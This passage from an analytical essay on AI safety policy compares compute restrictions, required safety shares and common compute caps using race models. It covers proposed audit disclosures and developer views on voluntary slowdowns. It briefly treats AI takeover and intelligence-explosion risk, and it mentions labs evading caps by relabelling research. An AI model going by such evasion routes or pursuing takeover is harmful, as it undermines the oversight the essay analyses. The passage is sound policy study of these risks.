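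These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of this compute fell from about a quarter before the restriction to about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only around 2%. OpenAI interprets this to mean that compute remains valuable and flexible under new controls, so researchers find other uses for it. Researchers' accounts supported this interpretation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to succeed.

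The episode shows that a developer can move compute between models within days, and that a limit on one model need not reduce total compute. The same is probably true of compute freed by a more efficient safety method. Without a rule or a budget that reserves it for safety, it will probably go to whatever researchers want to run next.

However, this case doesn't test the effect of cheaper safety training, because the restriction made work on Astra harder, whereas a better training method would make safety work easier. OpenAI also moved the compute because of a rule, so the figures don't show how much more safety work it would do if that work cost less. They cover one company for one week, and they count GPUs by model class without separating safety work from capability work. The starting level was unusual too, since most Astra-class runs in the preceding weeks were tests of new safeguards.

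### Required safeguards and limits on compute

A regulator could require safety measures whatever they cost, for example by making developers carry insurance against catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that insurers would enforce minimum safeguards, which would likely raise the standard across the industry. A regulator could also limit how much compute goes to capability research. Gan's race model allows a rough comparison of several approaches.

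| Case | Compute for capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 61% | 66% |
| Safety share of 25% required, up from 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One lab nearly stops capability research | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Common limit, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit, any delay allowed | 0.06% | 6% |

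The required safety share helps, although the labs respond by taking compute from customers to race faster. The common limits do better because all the labs slow down together, so none gains on the others. The last row shows an extreme policy, with capability research close to zero and a period of 69 months instead of 18. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It sets no penalties and does not limit their speed, so it is unlike any of the common limits.

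Dean and Larsen propose a limit that a company could adopt now. At their hypothetical company, the limit cuts capability research from 64% of compute to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Misuse classifiers and other research, including safety, each get 11%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

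A company could evade such a cap by relabelling its research or renting compute elsewhere, so the cap needs audits. Dean and Larsen suggest public disclosures about every two weeks, first under California's existing law on frontier AI and later in financial filings, where false statements carry more serious penalties. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

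Publishing these figures would also let competitors learn more about one another, and race models give conflicting results on whether that is good. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with two teams and the values used above, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when teams know either their own capabilities or everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results probably differ because firms in their model can respond when a rival speeds up, while teams in the older model choose only once. The newer model is a better fit for regular disclosures.

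If a rule sets a maximum failure rate and safety training becomes five times as efficient, a developer who only wants to comply can cut the compute it spends on safety training by 80%, as in the first row of the elasticity table. The developer saves compute, but the public gets no additional safety. A cap on compute becomes less restrictive as capability training becomes more efficient. After a fivefold gain, a 15% cap allows as much progress as 75% of compute did before, so a regulator would have to keep tightening it.

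### Developers on acting alone

Some developers argue that one company can improve the whole industry by adopting a safety practice first. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When new recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

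This mechanism raises competitors' private benefit from safety, so it should work best for practices that cost little. A company might adopt a new evaluation to avoid losing researchers, but it is less likely to give up months of progress for that reason. If safety training cost less, competitors would therefore be willing to copy more safety practices.

Slowing down looks less promising in Gan's race model. When one lab nearly stops its capability research, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three labs. The lab would also gain by breaking its promise to slow down. However, the model leaves out recruits, customers and reputation, so it doesn't rule out the influence that Amodei describes.

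Amodei acknowledges that staying in the lead, which gives a company the most influence over others, also speeds up the field. He rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees', and Amodei wants legislation that would include such evaluators, audits, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

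OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, holds a similar view. According to The Next Web, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce.
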